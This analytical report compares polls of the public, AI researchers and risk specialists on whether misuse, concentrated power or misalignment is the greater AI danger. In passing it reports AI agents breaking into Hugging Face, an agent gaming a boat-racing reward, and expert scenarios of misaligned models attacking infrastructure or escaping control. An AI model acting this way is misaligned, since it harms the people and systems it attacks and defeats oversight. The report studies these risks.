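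People distrust the government partly because they think companies have too much influence over officials, so a fear of company power can appear in polls as distrust of the government. In TechEquity's survey, 64% of Californians did not trust the federal government to control AI and 59% did not trust their state government. Focus group participants said that legislators listened too much to the technology industry. In a national poll published by Tech Oversight (2026), a US advocacy group, 54% said the Trump administration was too close to large technology companies and often put those companies' interests first, while 26% disagreed and 20% were unsure. The statement combines two claims, so it may have attracted people who believed only one of them.

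### Companies or the government?

In Fox News polls, the share of voters who saw "Big Tech" as a greater threat to the country's future than "big government" rose from 35% in 2019 to 52% in June 2026, according to *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*. The share who saw big government as the greater threat fell from 58% to 47%.

The new 5-point lead could be due to chance, because the margin of error on a lead works out to about 6 points with 1,002 respondents, before weighting. The change since 2019 is much more certain. The balance moved by 28 points, and the margin of error on that change would be roughly 9 points if the earlier poll was about as large. A change of president cannot explain the shift, because Donald Trump was in office both times.

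Chris Anderson, one of the pollsters, thinks voters are asking whether the rapid growth of technology companies has put too much power beyond public accountability. But neither option mentioned AI, and people have had other reasons to turn against these companies, including social media and the collection of personal data. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) reports a YouGov poll of about 1,200 adults in which 71% agreed with the title and 2% said the companies had too little power. This poll measures concern about power more directly than most AI polls do, but it also covers the whole tech industry, not only AI companies.

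People may also want AI companies to be able to refuse the government, even if they distrust those companies. Morning Consult polled people during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its AI model for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Most respondents (53%) said AI companies should be allowed to restrict such uses, and 29% said companies should have to give the military full access. These opinions may not have been firm, however, since 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

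### Party differences

Americans in both main parties are suspicious of AI companies, but they disagree much more about the government.

| Opinion | Source | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies want to give themselves more power | CBS News, May 2026 | 83% | 77% | 75% |
| Very concerned about government mass surveillance using AI | Morning Consult, February 2026 | 59% | Not given | 48% |
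| Government does too little to regulate AI | The Pulse of NH, October 2026 | 80% | 66% | 54% |
| High risk of greater economic inequality | The Pulse of NH, October 2026 | 66% | 57% | 36% |
| Government policy will not ensure appropriate use | CBS News, May 2026 | 80% | 76% | 47% |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans is 8 points on the companies' motives but 33 points on government policy. Republicans were answering about their own party's administration, so their answers might change under a Democratic president. The smaller gap on surveillance suggests that many Republicans still don't want the state to have surveillance tools. Travis M. likewise found no meaningful link between conservatism and concern about authoritarian control or concentration of power, but more conservative participants were somewhat less concerned about inequality, with a correlation of −0.22.

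### Outside the United States

In the US, 31% of people trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The global average was 54%, and the share in Singapore was 81%. Singapore's high share does not show that fear of state power is rare there, because people can trust the government to regulate companies and still dislike government surveillance.

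Answers also depend on which government the question is about. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, which covers 25 countries, found that more people trusted their own country and the European Union to regulate AI than trusted the US or China. Fear of institutional power may include fear of foreign states, which polls about a respondent's own government don't measure.

The research firm Diffusion tested different arguments for AI regulation in Britain. Its *UK Compass* reports that only one, the need to rein in the power of technology billionaires, appealed to supporters of both the left-wing Greens and the right-wing Reform UK. This cross-party appeal resembles the bipartisan suspicion of AI companies in the US, though an argument's appeal is not a measure of fear.

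Concentrated power is less prominent in a 2026 survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British research firm Public First. GZERO Media's article on the survey, *AI becomes a top global concern*, lists job losses, loss of human control over advanced AI and misuse by bad actors among the most common concerns. Many respondents said AI "taking control" was a major source of anxiety, but the article does not mention companies or governments taking control.

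## What worries AI researchers most?

AI researchers, like the American public, worry more about what people will do with AI than about what AI systems will do on their own. In the two largest surveys of researchers, false information and malicious use rank near the top, and misalignment ranks lower. But more than half of the researchers in one of these surveys gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

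The two surveys appear to contradict each other mostly because they asked different questions. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, showed researchers a list of dangers and asked how likely human extinction was. Nearly half put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10% or more. University College London (UCL) asked researchers to say in their own words what worried them most, and only 3% mentioned a threat to human existence.

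### Eleven dangers on a list

In October 2023, AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 researchers took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,345 of them rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. They could answer no concern, a little, substantial or extreme. The peer-reviewed version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) adds a figure for automation. Seven of the scenarios are shown here.

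| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern | Closest fear |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% | Mostly misuse |
| AI systems manipulate large-scale trends in public opinion | 79% | Unclear, since the wording doesn't mention who is behind it |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% | Misuse |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population | 73% | Institutional power |
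| AI worsens inequality by benefiting some people far more than others | 71% | Partly institutional power |
| Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | 47% | None, or institutional power |
| A powerful AI system has its goals set wrongly and causes a catastrophe | Between 30% and 71% | Misalignment |

All eleven scenarios passed 30%, and the top five in the table had the highest shares, so the figure for wrongly set goals must be between 30% and 71%. When Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ranked the scenarios by extreme concern alone, wrongly set goals came seventh, just behind biased AI making unjust situations worse. A more gradual kind of misalignment, in which AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce people's role in making decisions, came tenth, below people spending less time with each other.

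Concern about institutional power ranked higher. Authoritarian control tied with dangerous tools on the combined share and ranked third on extreme concern. It also ranked third in Travis M.'s study of the public.

The order partly reflects how the scenarios describe each danger. The one about false information required only that AI make it easy to spread, which was already true in 2023. The scenario about wrongly set goals ends in a catastrophe, so respondents who expected many small failures but no catastrophe had a reason to rate it low. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues make a similar point about their item on automation, which described an extreme outcome and drew less concern than a question about mass unemployment in a national poll of voters. They also acknowledge that the ratings mix likelihood with severity.

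Other answers suggest that researchers take misalignment seriously but do not consider it the most urgent problem. AI Impacts gave respondents a summary of computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of them, 54% said this was a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% said it was harder than other problems in AI. However, they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

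The researchers AI Impacts surveyed also expected AI systems to behave in surprising ways, but were less sure that the systems would seek power. About 82% thought it likely or very likely that at least some leading systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, as an OpenAI agent did in a boat-racing game. Of the eleven traits in the survey, taking actions to attain power was the only one that the median respondent gave less than an even chance.

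### How likely do they think extinction is?

AI Impacts asked respondents to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five possible effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the worst outcome was 5%, and the mean was 9%. 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance.

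Respondents also estimated the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer to the basic version was again 5%, but the mean was 16.2%, and 47% of respondents answered 10% or more. Other versions, which AI Impacts assigned at random, had medians of 5% or 10%.

The mean is much higher than the median because a few people gave very high answers. If five researchers answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60%, the median, or middle answer, would be 5% and the mean would be 16.2%, as in the survey. Because very high answers affect the mean more than the median, a campaigner can cite the mean and a sceptic can cite the median from the same survey.

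Neither figure measures fear of misalignment alone, because researchers worried about misuse or institutional power could also have given a high answer. A terrorist could cause extinction with an AI-designed virus, and a dictator with obedient AI could disempower almost everyone.

The figures don't measure the chance that everyone dies, either. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligent AI would be catastrophic, says the median view in these surveys is something like a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". But a respondent who expected people to survive without any power over their future would also have answered yes to "disempowerment". In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace concedes that it is unclear how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share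 is low. She also writes that researchers seem to express more concern about other issues.

Surveys with other questions have given quite different impressions of how worried researchers are. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of 327 researchers in computational linguistics, in which 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors, in which 72% were optimistic about where AI will end up and 17% were pessimistic. These results may be compatible with a median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction, because someone who gives that estimate can reasonably be called an optimist.

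### From 2016 to the fourth survey

The median probability researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT came out between the last two, and researchers then moved their forecast for machines that can do every task from 2060 to 2047. Over the same period, the mean for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the mean on the basic extinction question barely changed, from 15.7% to 16.2%. It seems that researchers can expect powerful AI much sooner without thinking it more likely to end in disaster.

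The share of respondents who wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. AI Impacts defined safety research broadly enough to include making algorithms easier to interpret, so the answers don't show how many researchers wanted more work on extinction risk.

AI Impacts ran the survey a fourth time in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the 1,489 people who answered the question on extinction or severe disempowerment gave a median probability of 10% and a mean of 18%.

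The change in concern may have been small, even though the median doubled from 5% to 10%. The 1,489 answers came from 94% of respondents, which suggests that the new figures combine all versions of the question. Combining the versions for 2023 gives a mean of about 16.6%, with about 46.5% of respondents answering 10% or more. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share answering 10% or more passes one half. It would have been enough for about four in every hundred respondents to move up to 10%. The rise in the mean, from 16.6% to 18%, is about as large as chance alone could produce with samples of this size.

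### Worries in researchers' own words

In the summer of 2024, UCL surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in universities, companies and governments across more than 90 countries. One question was "What worries you most about AI?" In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes how the team sorted 3,718 answers. They tried automated methods but found that they captured more of the variety by reading the answers and revising the categories as they went. Karanam did most of this coding herself and acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

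The most relevant of the categories are below.

| Category | Share | UCL's description |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Intentional harm by members of the public or criminals |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | AI spreading false or misleading content |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing workers or reducing job opportunities |
| Hype | 5.1% | Exaggerated claims about AI |
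| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Ensuring AI fits human values and stays under control |
| Power concentration | 3.9% | A few dominant actors controlling AI |
| Inequality | 3.8% | Unequal distribution of benefits and harms |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Advanced AI causing catastrophic or irreversible harm |
| Profit-driven | 3.2% | Private priorities coming before the public interest |
| Technology companies | 2.1% | Criticism of their control and behaviour |
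| Disempowerment | 1.0% | People losing agency or meaning through automation |

The shares in UCL's full table of about 50 categories add up to about 137%, so an answer could count under more than one category, unlike in the Civiqs poll. The 3% figure for existential risk is the share of researchers whose answer mentioned it, perhaps along with other things, although Karanam describes it as the share who were "most worried" about it.

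Because of this overlap, adding categories together gives only an upper limit on the share of researchers who mentioned at least one of them. Between 4.0% and 8.4% mentioned alignment and control, existential risk or disempowerment, the categories closest to misalignment. Between 3.9% and 9.2% mentioned power concentration, the profit motive or technology companies, the categories closest to institutional power. The survey therefore doesn't show that researchers fear one more than the other.

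Misuse is ahead, though it is unclear by how much. UCL's "misuse" category covers incorrect or inappropriate use, while deliberate harm falls mostly under "malicious use". Yet UCL's example of "misuse" is an answer about a powerful tool in the wrong hands, which sounds deliberate. Karanam notes that few respondents described specific cases. A researcher who wrote only "misuse" might have been thinking of a fraudster, a careless doctor or a secret police force, so deliberate misuse could account for anything from 10.6% to 20.5% of the answers. The "malicious use" category also includes some fear of institutional power, such as one respondent's complaint about armed forces and profit-hungry corporations.

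More researchers complained about hype than about existential risk. Another 5.4% were worried that the public misunderstands AI. Similarly, in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 55% said people's concerns about future risks from AI come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Since 58% also gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, some respondents must have held both views. They may think the public fears the wrong scenario or is too afraid of the right one.

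### The dispute over AI Impacts' results

Karanam calls UCL's findings a corrective to media hype about existential risk. They support a broader objection that AI Impacts' survey, by listing remote dangers and asking for their probabilities, makes researchers seem more worried about them than they are. Few people would volunteer that they fear engineered viruses, but most will tick "substantial concern" when a survey describes one. Someone who has never thought about extinction might type 5% into an empty box because it feels like a small number.

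According to Grace and colleagues, Karger and colleagues found in 2023 that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were far lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X".

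AI Impacts replies that a researcher who believes the risk is 0.0001%, and feels obliged to enter a whole number, would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also answered 10% or more, which is hard to explain as a clumsy attempt to express a tiny risk. This is a reasonable defence of the upper half of the answers, but it's less convincing for someone who wrote 5% with no definite probability in mind.

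Grace also points out that researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher estimates than those who had not. One might expect lower estimates from this group if the numbers seemed absurd on reflection. However, people who already think AI is dangerous have more reason to think about it, so we can't infer from their answers how more thought would change other people's.

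The list does not seem to have steered respondents towards remote dangers, since the two scenarios about AI systems with the wrong goals ranked only seventh and tenth. Grace adds that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. Seeing a list may still have made respondents more concerned about every scenario, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages.

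AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents different versions of the extinction question, so only about a quarter answered the one about extinction within 100 years. Some critics misread this as a sign that the rest refused to answer. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.

Others suspect that people who fear AI were more likely to take part. AI Impacts' main reply is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines. This makes it unlikely that people already worried about AI produced the result, but it also means that some of the estimates came from people who chose an answer option saying they couldn't remember thinking about the subject. Their answers are better evidence that researchers don't dismiss the danger than that its probability is 5%.

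Grace largely accepts this. She says the forecasts are rough and that experts' answers change with the wording. But she argues that the survey can still disprove the assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. She in turn criticizes UCL's survey because it had a lower response rate, was less open about how it chose its sample, and apparently discarded 20% of the completed questionnaires.

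### Why both surveys can be accurate

A hypothetical researcher, Mei, might think there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction. In AI Impacts' survey, she would be among the majority who gave at least 5%. She might also say that wrongly set goals deserve substantial concern and that false information deserves extreme concern. If UCL then asked what worried her most, her honest answer would be "deepfakes", and the coders would have no reason to classify it as existential risk.

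Ordinary dangers also get far lower percentages when researchers have to bring them up themselves. False information concerned 86% of the researchers who saw it on AI Impacts' list, but only 8.8% mentioned misinformation to UCL, about a tenth of that share. Inequality fell from 71% to 3.8%, about a nineteenth. Wrongly set goals concerned between 30% and 71%, and 4.0% mentioned alignment and control, between a seventh and an eighteenth. The categories don't match exactly and the samples differ, but the drop for misalignment doesn't seem much larger than the drop for other dangers. UCL's 3% figure for extinction is no more proof that researchers are unconcerned about it than its 3.8% figure is for inequality.

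Jobs are a partial exception, since they came fourth in UCL's answers but automation ranked ninth by extreme concern on AI Impacts' list. AI Impacts described an economy in which most people have become powerless, while a UCL respondent could just write that people will lose work.

In both surveys, false information and malicious use broadly rank above misalignment as concerns. The results on extinction are also compatible, since many researchers consider it possible but few name it as their main worry. Karanam writes that her survey suggests AI researchers are not concerned about the existential threat of AI, but her question could only show what comes to mind first. AI Impacts' 5% is also not evidence that researchers fear extinction most.

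### Whom do researchers trust?

Researchers' views of institutions help explain why authoritarian control ranks so high. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences how much they trusted various organizations to shape AI in the public interest. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports high trust in international bodies and scientific organizations, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in national militaries, Chinese technology companies and Facebook.

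This survey is now mainly of historical interest because it took place three years before ChatGPT's release and long before the companies' recent disputes over military use. As in polls of the public, respondents may distrust an institution without fearing its power.

Some researchers say their main fear is concentrated power. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, considers warnings of an AI takeover overblown. According to TVW, he thinks the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", because people will get nearly all their information through AI.

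### Since the summer of 2026

UCL's survey and all four of AI Impacts' surveys took place before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and their respondents were judging much weaker AI systems than today's. More recently, between October 1 and 9, 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, had published or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning.

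Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 37.9% of respondents considered malicious use, such as cyberattacks, disinformation or biological weapons, the main danger of the next ten years. Another 28.2% chose structural effects, such as a few companies gaining concentrated power, economic upheaval and weaker institutions. Fewer still chose misalignment. The question compares the three fears almost directly, although someone who chose structural effects might have been thinking only of the economy.

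Malicious use leads structural effects by 10 points, or about ten people. Even in a random sample of this size, chance could produce a gap of up to about 16 points, so the lead is not reliable.

In Cybernews' poll, more than four in ten researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an AI-caused catastrophe this century. Similarly, 41% to 51% of respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or severe disempowerment. But a "catastrophe" need not be nearly as bad as extinction, and the margin of error on Cybernews' figure is about 10 points, so the poll doesn't clearly show whether the events of the summer made researchers more afraid. Cybernews also found that 30.4% thought it very plausible that AI that can improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3% thought it somewhat plausible. But 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on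 humanity to be good.

The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that, before 2050, advanced AI will cause extinction or a comparably permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Their answers differed widely. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg put the risk at between 60% and 80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak. Some said that nobody knows enough to estimate the risk, a view that a median of the percentages would leave out.

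## What worries specialists in AI risk most?

Specialists in AI risk also tend to worry more about what people might do with AI than about misaligned AI. When Saeri and colleagues asked a panel of 272 specialists in late 2025 what concerned them most over the next five years, weapons and cyberattacks came first and the concentration of power came second. Misalignment was not in the top five. But in an older survey about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent, specialists assigned about half of the total probability to scenarios with misaligned systems.

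Both results can be right. Criminals or armies could do enormous damage within five years using AI much like today's, whereas a permanent AI takeover would probably require far more capable systems.

### How the Delphi study worked

To join the panel, experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. The panel included staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes, government policymakers, and people who manage AI risk at banks and other large companies, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the research team's summary of the results. Only nine said they worked at a company developing the most advanced AI.

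More experts on the panel claimed knowledge of governance failure (155) or of AI's lack of transparency (163) than of misalignment (125), and others specialized in privacy, discrimination or the environment. A survey limited to people who study misalignment might have produced a different ranking.

Experts first marked which of 24 risks they knew about, then rated the severity of only those risks. Of these experts, 84 said they knew about weapons and cyberattacks, 80 about power centralization and just 34 about environmental harm. For each risk, MIT FutureTech, the group behind the study, asked "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" by 2030. The experts spread 100 points over five levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic.

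They did this in September 2025 and could revise their answers in October and November. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

Spreading points lets experts express uncertainty that a single score would hide. Suppose one expert puts 50 points on "substantial" and 50 on "severe", and another puts 25 points on each level from "minor" to "catastrophic". Both answers give a severity score of 3.5 out of 5, but the first expert sees no chance of a catastrophe and the second sees a 25% chance. This is how dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics could tie on severity despite their different chances of catastrophe.

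### The chance of a catastrophe by 2030

The experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe in two possible futures. Under "business as usual", companies and governments take no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table shows the experts' average estimates for each case.

| Risk | Closest fear | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
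|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Misuse or misalignment | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Misuse | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | Institutional power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | Mostly institutional power | 16.6% | 7% |

The 17% for misalignment follows from the 8-point fall to 9% that Saeri and colleagues report.

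Misuse ranks ahead of institutional power and misalignment, but the order is uncertain. The 95% ranges for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1% to 27.5%) and power centralization (12.1% to 24.8%) mostly overlap. The study provides better evidence that specialists take all three risks seriously than that they worry about one of them most.

Different experts rated each risk, so the table partly compares groups of experts as well as risks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that someone who has spent years studying a danger may be especially worried about it. Environmental harm may be an example. It was given a 12% chance of catastrophe with mitigations in place, the same as weapons and cyberattacks, but the few experts who rated it had all claimed knowledge of it. When the whole panel chose its top concerns from all 24 risks, environmental harm was not in the top five.

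The experts thought mitigations would help with every risk. Their estimated chance of catastrophe falls by more than half for competitive dynamics, and by about two-fifths to a half for weapons, power centralization and misalignment. The large fall for competitive dynamics is surprising, since companies in a race have little reason to slow down. The scenario may explain it, because it assumes that companies and governments make an effort, and so treats part of the problem as already solved.

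Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short, and they concede that experts may have imagined different policies. They also point out that a risk that starts high has more room to fall. The reductions therefore don't show which risk would be easiest to reduce.

One expert called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to profit from it. Technical safeguards would do little to prevent this. An AI system that refuses to help terrorists and reliably follows its owner's instructions could still make its owner far more powerful than anyone else.

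### A low bar for "catastrophic"

Experts put the chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks cause a catastrophe by 2030 at about one in five. Financial losses of $100 billion, or about $12 for each person in the world, are enough to reach the study's top level of harm, even without mass death. That level also covers threats to the existence of humanity, so an expert who expected a very expensive wave of cybercrime and one who expected human extinction could both put their points on "catastrophic".

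The bar was even lower in a trial version, at $10 billion, but the experts who tested the survey thought this was too little. Estimates of the yearly damage from cybercrime were already higher. Raising the bar left a gap in the scale. "Severe" losses still ended at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion does not fit any level.

The threshold for "catastrophic" also differs between kinds of harm. An attack that killed 900,000 people would be only "severe" by its death toll, while a fraud that cost $100 billion would be "catastrophic". On the scale for democracy, the breakdown of institutions or an authoritarian takeover is "severe", and only global democratic collapse or locked-in authoritarian rule is "catastrophic". But on the separate scale for privacy, a total surveillance state is "catastrophic".

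This makes it hard to compare misuse with institutional power. A cyberattack could reach the top level through financial damage alone. If a president used AI to seize power in one country, an expert using the scale for democracy would have to rate it only severe unless the regime became permanent. Saeri and colleagues note that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, and may have found security disasters easier to picture than gradual social change.

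Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that set a higher death threshold, about 800 million, and produced far lower estimates for 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%. The forecasters were also different people from the Delphi panel, so the threshold explains only part of the gap.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, but these estimates can't simply be combined into an overall probability, because the risks are not independent. A single attack on the banking system might count under weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, and weak security, and a race between companies could make many disasters more likely at once. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the overall probability, and they warn readers not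 to infer that it is high.

### The experts' top three concerns

The question about top concerns avoids the problem of different experts rating different risks, because everyone chose up to three from the full list. The five most common choices were:

| Risk | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
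| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

If the experts had each picked three of the 24 risks at random, about 12.5% would have picked any given risk. Weapons and cyberattacks got about twice that share, but nearly three-quarters of the experts left them out. Their lead over power centralization is also small, at nine people at most, and could easily be due to chance.

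Misalignment was not among the five, so at most 21.6% of the experts chose it. This is a low share for a panel in which 46% claimed expertise in misalignment. Even if everyone who chose it came from that group, fewer than half of the group considered it one of the three most worrying risks of the next five years.

However, the list splits each of the three fears across several headings, which affects how high any of them can rank. An expert who feared that AI systems would escape human control could have chosen misalignment, dangerous capabilities, loss of human agency, or "multi-agent risks" (harm that arises when many AI systems interact). Misuse includes fraud and disinformation as well as weapons.

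Fear of institutional power is also split across headings. Besides "power centralization", some of it probably went to "disinformation and influence", which the study classes as misuse but which includes malicious surveillance and automated censorship. "Power centralization" also covers the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so some experts who chose it may have been thinking mainly about inequality. The shares for related headings can't simply be added together, because one expert could choose several.

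Like AI researchers, specialists worry about false information. Disinformation ranked third, and "loss of consensus reality", which refers to AI-made misinformation so personalized that people no longer agree on basic facts, tied for fourth.

### Why "dangerous capabilities" fits two fears

The risk with the highest chance of catastrophe is "dangerous capabilities", which means that AI systems have abilities that could cause mass harm, such as deceiving people, designing weapons, hacking, or spreading copies of themselves. It is also one of the hardest risks to classify, because its definition covers harm caused by malicious people, misaligned systems or a simple failure.

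"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers what people do with AI, while "dangerous capabilities" covers what AI can do. If an AI system can design a deadly virus, a terrorist could ask it to, or the system could do so in pursuit of its own goals if it is misaligned. Saeri and colleagues say that an AI helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both categories.

An analyst could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same results, depending on how they classify dangerous capabilities. The study groups these with misalignment, under the safety and failures of AI systems, and on that basis an analyst could report that the gravest risk comes from AI systems themselves. But an analyst who counted dangerous capabilities as misuse could report that the two gravest risks both come from people.

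The experts' comments support the second reading a little more. Saeri and colleagues published five representative comments under this heading, and three of them are mainly about weapons. One expert argued that AI-enhanced drones had already caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in the Russia-Ukraine war. Armies use these drones deliberately, so by the study's definitions they belong under weapons. Another expert worried about AI models for biology, and a third about cyberweapons and chemical or biological attacks. But five comments can't show what the 120 experts who claimed knowledge of dangerous capabilities had in mind.

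### What divides the experts on misalignment

Experts differed sharply over how many points to assign to "catastrophic". Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime. Few individual experts may therefore have given an answer close to the average of about 17% for misalignment. For example, the average would also be 17% if one expert in five said 85% and the rest said 0%.

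Some experts thought the danger was close. Extrapolating from tests of AI systems, one expected that by 2030 the best models would reliably complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours. A misaligned model could then carry out a long and sophisticated cyberattack on critical infrastructure, perhaps before anyone noticed that it was misaligned. Another imagined an AI system that controls laboratory experiments and, while trying to solve a human problem, creates a virus that leaks and kills everyone.

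Others expected damage on a smaller scale. One argued that the next five years would bring not a single superintelligent system but many narrow ones, each pursuing a goal such as maximizing profit or running a power grid. This expert expected their mistakes to cause real economic and social harm, but not an all-or-nothing outcome. Still others doubted that AI has goals at all. One wrote that current tools were not advanced enough to create their own goals, and that developers were unlikely to release any that were.

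The answers depend partly on timing. An expert who considers misalignment the greatest danger of the century could still give it few points if she doesn't expect sufficiently powerful systems before 2030. Saeri and colleagues chose a five-year period so that experts could judge from visible trends, and this favours dangers already under way.

The panel also finished about eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That attack was far from a catastrophe on the study's scale, but it is evidence that AI systems can attack without human direction. Some experts might give misalignment more points today.

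### Who should act

The experts mostly agreed that two groups were highly or primarily responsible for dealing with nearly all 24 risks: the developers of general-purpose AI, and the governments, regulators and standards bodies that oversee them. The experts considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable.

Many Americans distrust both AI companies and the federal government. The experts rated who has the duty and the ability to act, not whom they trust. One expert thought only governments could defuse the race between developers, especially between countries.

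Saeri and colleagues worry that AI companies and governments could fail together. A company that spends time on safety may fall behind its rivals, so it has a reason to press the government for weaker rules. If it succeeds, AI companies' power also makes misuse and misalignment more likely. Experts who chose power centralization as a top concern may have been thinking of this effect as well as domination.

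### When the question is about existential catastrophe

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) is an older survey that covers only the very worst outcomes. In August 2020, Clarke and colleagues invited 135 researchers at leading organizations for AI safety and governance to take part, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and say how likely it was that each of five scenarios was responsible.

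Three of the scenarios involved misaligned systems. In one, a single hostile AI system quickly becomes powerful enough to dominate the world. In another, developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and people permanently lose control once the systems are capable enough. In the third, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity gradually and permanently loses some of its influence over the future. The other two scenarios were a war between humans that AI made possible or made worse, and deliberate misuse of AI outside such a war.

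No scenario stood out as the most likely. The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five, and 20% for "other scenarios". The median combined probability for the three misalignment scenarios was 50%. Misalignment therefore looks no more likely than misuse when its scenarios are considered separately, but much more likely when they are combined.

These probabilities don't show how likely respondents thought a catastrophe was. A researcher who thought there was a 4% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, and attributed half of that risk to misalignment, would put the risk from misalignment at 2%. Another who put the total at 40% and attributed the same share to misalignment would put it at 20%.

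Although the medians were similar, respondents disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while nearly two-thirds of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about the odds for a fair die).

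None of the five scenarios was specifically about institutional power. A researcher who feared a permanent dictatorship could have put it under misuse or under "other scenarios", which had the highest median. Clarke and colleagues write that most of the other scenarios respondents described had no public write-up.

Of those surveyed, 69% had already lowered their estimate for the classic scenario of one hostile superintelligence since they began working in the field. Clarke and colleagues suggest that some may have come to believe that another catastrophe would happen first, so the lower estimates don't necessarily mean that respondents thought the scenario less plausible in itself.

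The survey took place more than two years before ChatGPT came out, so it is mainly of historical interest. It also drew on a narrower group than the Delphi panel, since all the respondents worked on AI safety or governance and many of their organizations had been founded to study extreme risks. But the different questions alone could produce much of the contrast between the two surveys. Clarke and colleagues set no deadline and asked only about existential catastrophes, which excludes events such as a single cyberattack that costs $100 billion.

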